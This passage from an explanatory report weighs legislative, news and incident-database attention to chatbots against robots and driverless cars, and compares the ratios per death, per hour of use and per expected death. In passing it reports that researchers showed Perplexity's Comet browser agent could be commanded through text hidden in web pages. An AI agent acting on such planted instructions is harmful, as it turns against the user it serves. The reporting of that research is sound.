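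Robots get the least legislation. A Massachusetts bill would ban the manufacture, sale and use of armed robots, and forbid people to use robots to threaten or restrain anyone. It passed the state's House by 155 votes to 1, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). Both chambers in California unanimously approved a similar bill in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it because he thought it would restrict the police too much. Legislators are evidently interested in regulating robots even when the robots can't talk. But these bills cover the misuse of robots by people, and not ordinary accidents in which a learned controller swings a robot's arm into someone.

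The Robot Report describes two robotics bills in Congress, both about competition with other countries. One would set up a commission on US competitiveness, and the other would stop the government from buying humanoids from certain foreign suppliers. Among the bill counts, this is the best evidence for the neglect claim, though there were very few general-purpose robots to legislate about.

### No good count of news coverage

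Nobody seems to have published a study that counts news stories by type of AI system and compares that coverage with harm. In 2018 Brennen and two colleagues studied 760 articles from British news outlets and found that nearly 60% were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. Their study predates ChatGPT and wasn't designed to distinguish systems that produce language from those that don't.

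Search data is a common substitute. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term, to detect surges in public attention. But people search for "ChatGPT" to open it, so raw search volume would greatly exaggerate concern about its safety.

A proper study would draw a random sample of stories about automated systems since about 2015 from a fixed set of newspapers and broadcasters. Researchers would need to search for words such as "robot", "autopilot" and "algorithm" as well as "AI", because a story about Knight Capital in 2012 probably wouldn't have used the term "AI". Two people would then independently record what kind of system each story described, whether the system talked, and whether the story was about a danger.

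Comparing similar events would reveal more. Researchers could count the news stories published in the month after each death that investigators linked to a factory robot, driverless car or chatbot. They would have to adjust for the victim's age, whether the death happened in public and whether the family sued, since these all affect coverage. If deaths linked to chatbots still got much more coverage than the others, that would provide evidence, now lacking, that attention follows fluent language.

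### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI, mostly from the news. It held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. By November 2026, its numbering had reached incident 1825, in which an autonomous bus hit a stone wall during a passenger trial in Toyooka, Japan.

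Deepfakes, rather than chatbots or cars, dominate the recent entries. TechRound reports that 179 of the 346 cases from 2025 involved these realistic fake images, videos or sound recordings. Making deepfake videos is also the most common purpose of the systems recorded in the MIT AI Risk Repository. A deepfake may contain fluent speech, but the harm comes from a person who uses it to cheat or humiliate someone. Cars have also featured heavily. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists Tesla first among companies whose systems were involved in incidents, with 39 to Facebook's 36.

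Researcher Simon Mylius told TIME that trends in the database were very difficult to see because its loose structure puts cars and chatbots together. He and his colleagues have used a language model to sort the entries by type of harm and severity.

Totals depend heavily on what counts as an incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that lists about 17,600 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. One entry, recorded as having caused no direct harm, is a warning by China's minister of state security about foreign spies using AI.

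*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes three filters that an event must pass before it enters a public database. Someone has to recognise that AI caused the harm, the news has to reach a person who reports it, and the database has to pick up that report. Small differences at each stage multiply. Suppose a fatal driverless-car crash has a 90% chance of passing each filter, while an unfair credit decision has chances of 20%, 30% and 30%:

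- Fatal crash: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73
- Credit decision: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.018

The database would then contain about 40 crashes for every credit case, even if the two were equally common. The framework's examples of events that are very likely to be recorded are a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral and a fatal autonomous-vehicle crash that a regulator investigates. Only the chatbot produces language, so collecting cases from the news favours shocking or officially investigated events more clearly than it favours events involving language.

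News coverage may miss much of the harm specific to conversation. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency and subtle persuasion build up slowly and seldom produce an event journalists can report.

Editors' choices also affect the numbers. Atherton (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, including clusters about autonomous vehicles and about Kosovo. Some entries were new events, but others came from editors working through older coverage, so a jump in autonomous vehicle incidents could reflect one editor's project. Counting the news reports attached to each incident doesn't solve this, because *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) finds that the count isn't a true measure of media attention.

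*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, while familiarity may later lead journalists to ignore them. Incident counts therefore partly reflect attention, which distorts any comparison between news coverage and recorded incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tries to correct for this by combining incident reports with search data, reporting delays and exposure. For cars, it can measure exposure using the autonomous miles that companies report to California. No state collects comparable data on hours of chatbot use or robot operation.

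### What developers disclose about agents

Surveys show that companies publish little about the safety of even well-known AI agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information about 30 agents and asked the developers for corrections. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a safety document specific to the agent rather than the language model inside it. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had found similarly limited disclosure a year earlier in *The AI Agent Index*.

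The gap matters because an agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and permissions as well as its model. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser that can act for its user, had one of the highest levels of autonomy in the index. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluations specific to it, although security researchers had shown that attackers could give it commands through text hidden in a web page.

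The index groups its agents by how people use them, which allows a small test of the fluency claim. Each agent has eight safety entries, and the table shows how many Staufer and colleagues couldn't fill.

| Kind of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 60% |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 66% |

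How much developers disclose about an agent seems to depend more on who makes it than on whether people mainly talk to it. Developers disclose the most about agents that people mainly talk to, which fits the fluency claim, but the large AI companies make several of these chat applications and publish more about safety than other developers do. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight entries, and programmers use it through a command line to edit files and run code.

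Robots, driverless cars, trading programs and weapons don't appear in the index. To qualify, an agent had to be able to make changes on a computer, choose its own tools and handle general-purpose tasks, and the public had to be able to use it without engineering skills. A driverless car fails because it does one job, and a bank's trading program fails because the public can't use it. The criteria also excluded language-based agents that do only legal work, so the researchers weren't selecting for fluent language alone. But public interest helped some agents qualify, since 10,000 Google searches were enough to meet the impact requirement.

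The index therefore can't show whether agents that don't talk get less testing than those that do. Someone could find out by filling in the same eight entries for 30 driverless cars, warehouse robots and trading systems, with a separate column for information that companies must give a regulator but needn't publish. Without that column, a broker that undergoes inspections could look less accountable than a chatbot company that simply publishes more about itself.

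### Three ways to divide attention by harm

Someone asking whether chatbots get too much attention compared with driverless cars could measure attention by counting state bills. There were about 100 on companion chatbots in 2026 and 67 on driverless vehicles in 2025.

No official body records deaths in which a chatbot played a part, so this comparison uses an assumed total of ten. For driverless cars, it includes only Elaine Herzberg's death, although a safety driver was aboard, and excludes crashes that other drivers caused. That gives 10 bills per death for chatbots and 67 for driverless cars, so cars get about seven times as much attention per death.

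Exposure reverses the result. Self-driving vehicles have covered 360 million miles in the United States, according to a report that Pluribus News cites. At an average of 15 mph, that is 24 million hours. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 each spent half an hour a week with it, they would have used it for about 20 billion hours in a year. The death rates would be

- chatbots: 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 per billion hours
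- driverless cars: 1 ÷ 0.024 ≈ 42 per billion hours.

Chatbots now get 200 bills for each death per billion hours, and cars get 1.6.

The last comparison allows for a disaster that hasn't happened. If there were a one in 10,000 chance that language models help to kill a million people, that would add 100 expected deaths. The same chance of a fault or hack across a whole fleet of driverless cars that kills 1,000 people would add 0.1, and cars would again come out ahead.

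| What attention is divided by | Chatbots | Driverless cars | Which gets more attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded deaths | 10 | 67 | Cars, by about 7 times |
| Deaths per billion hours of use | 200 | 1.6 | Chatbots, by about 125 times |
| Recorded and expected deaths | 0.9 | 61 | Cars, by about 67 times |

Better data would change these numbers a good deal. A second death would halve the figure for cars in the first two rows, and the estimate of chatbot use is little more than a guess. But even perfect data wouldn't settle which row to use, because the rows are useful for different decisions. A passenger deciding whether to get into a car cares about the risk per hour. A health department cares about the total number of deaths, even if it is high only because a product has a billion users. A government preparing for disasters has to consider deaths that nobody has recorded.

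People who say that chatbots get attention "out of proportion" to their danger have usually chosen one of these denominators without saying so. That choice can determine how much the estimated chance of catastrophe matters. If expected deaths are also divided by hours of use, chatbots get more attention than cars if the chance of disaster is one in 10,000, but less if it is above roughly one in 740. But dividing by hours makes little sense for a biological attack, which one malicious user could cause in an afternoon.

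Another reasonable choice is to count only the harm a system adds. US drivers have about 278 fatal crashes per billion hours, so the driverless rate of 42 would mean fewer deaths than before. A chatbot might also prevent some suicides while contributing to others. If a system prevents more deaths than it causes, its added harm is negative and the ratio of attention to harm is no longer meaningful, but there may still be good reasons to regulate it.

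The comparison should also match bills to the harms they address. Companion-chatbot bills deal with self-harm, sexual content and deception, and would do almost nothing to stop a biological attack. Only a handful of state bills in 2026 dealt with catastrophes. Someone who accepts the estimate of 100 expected deaths could therefore think that legislators give plenty of attention to chatbots but far too little to the most dangerous thing language models might do.
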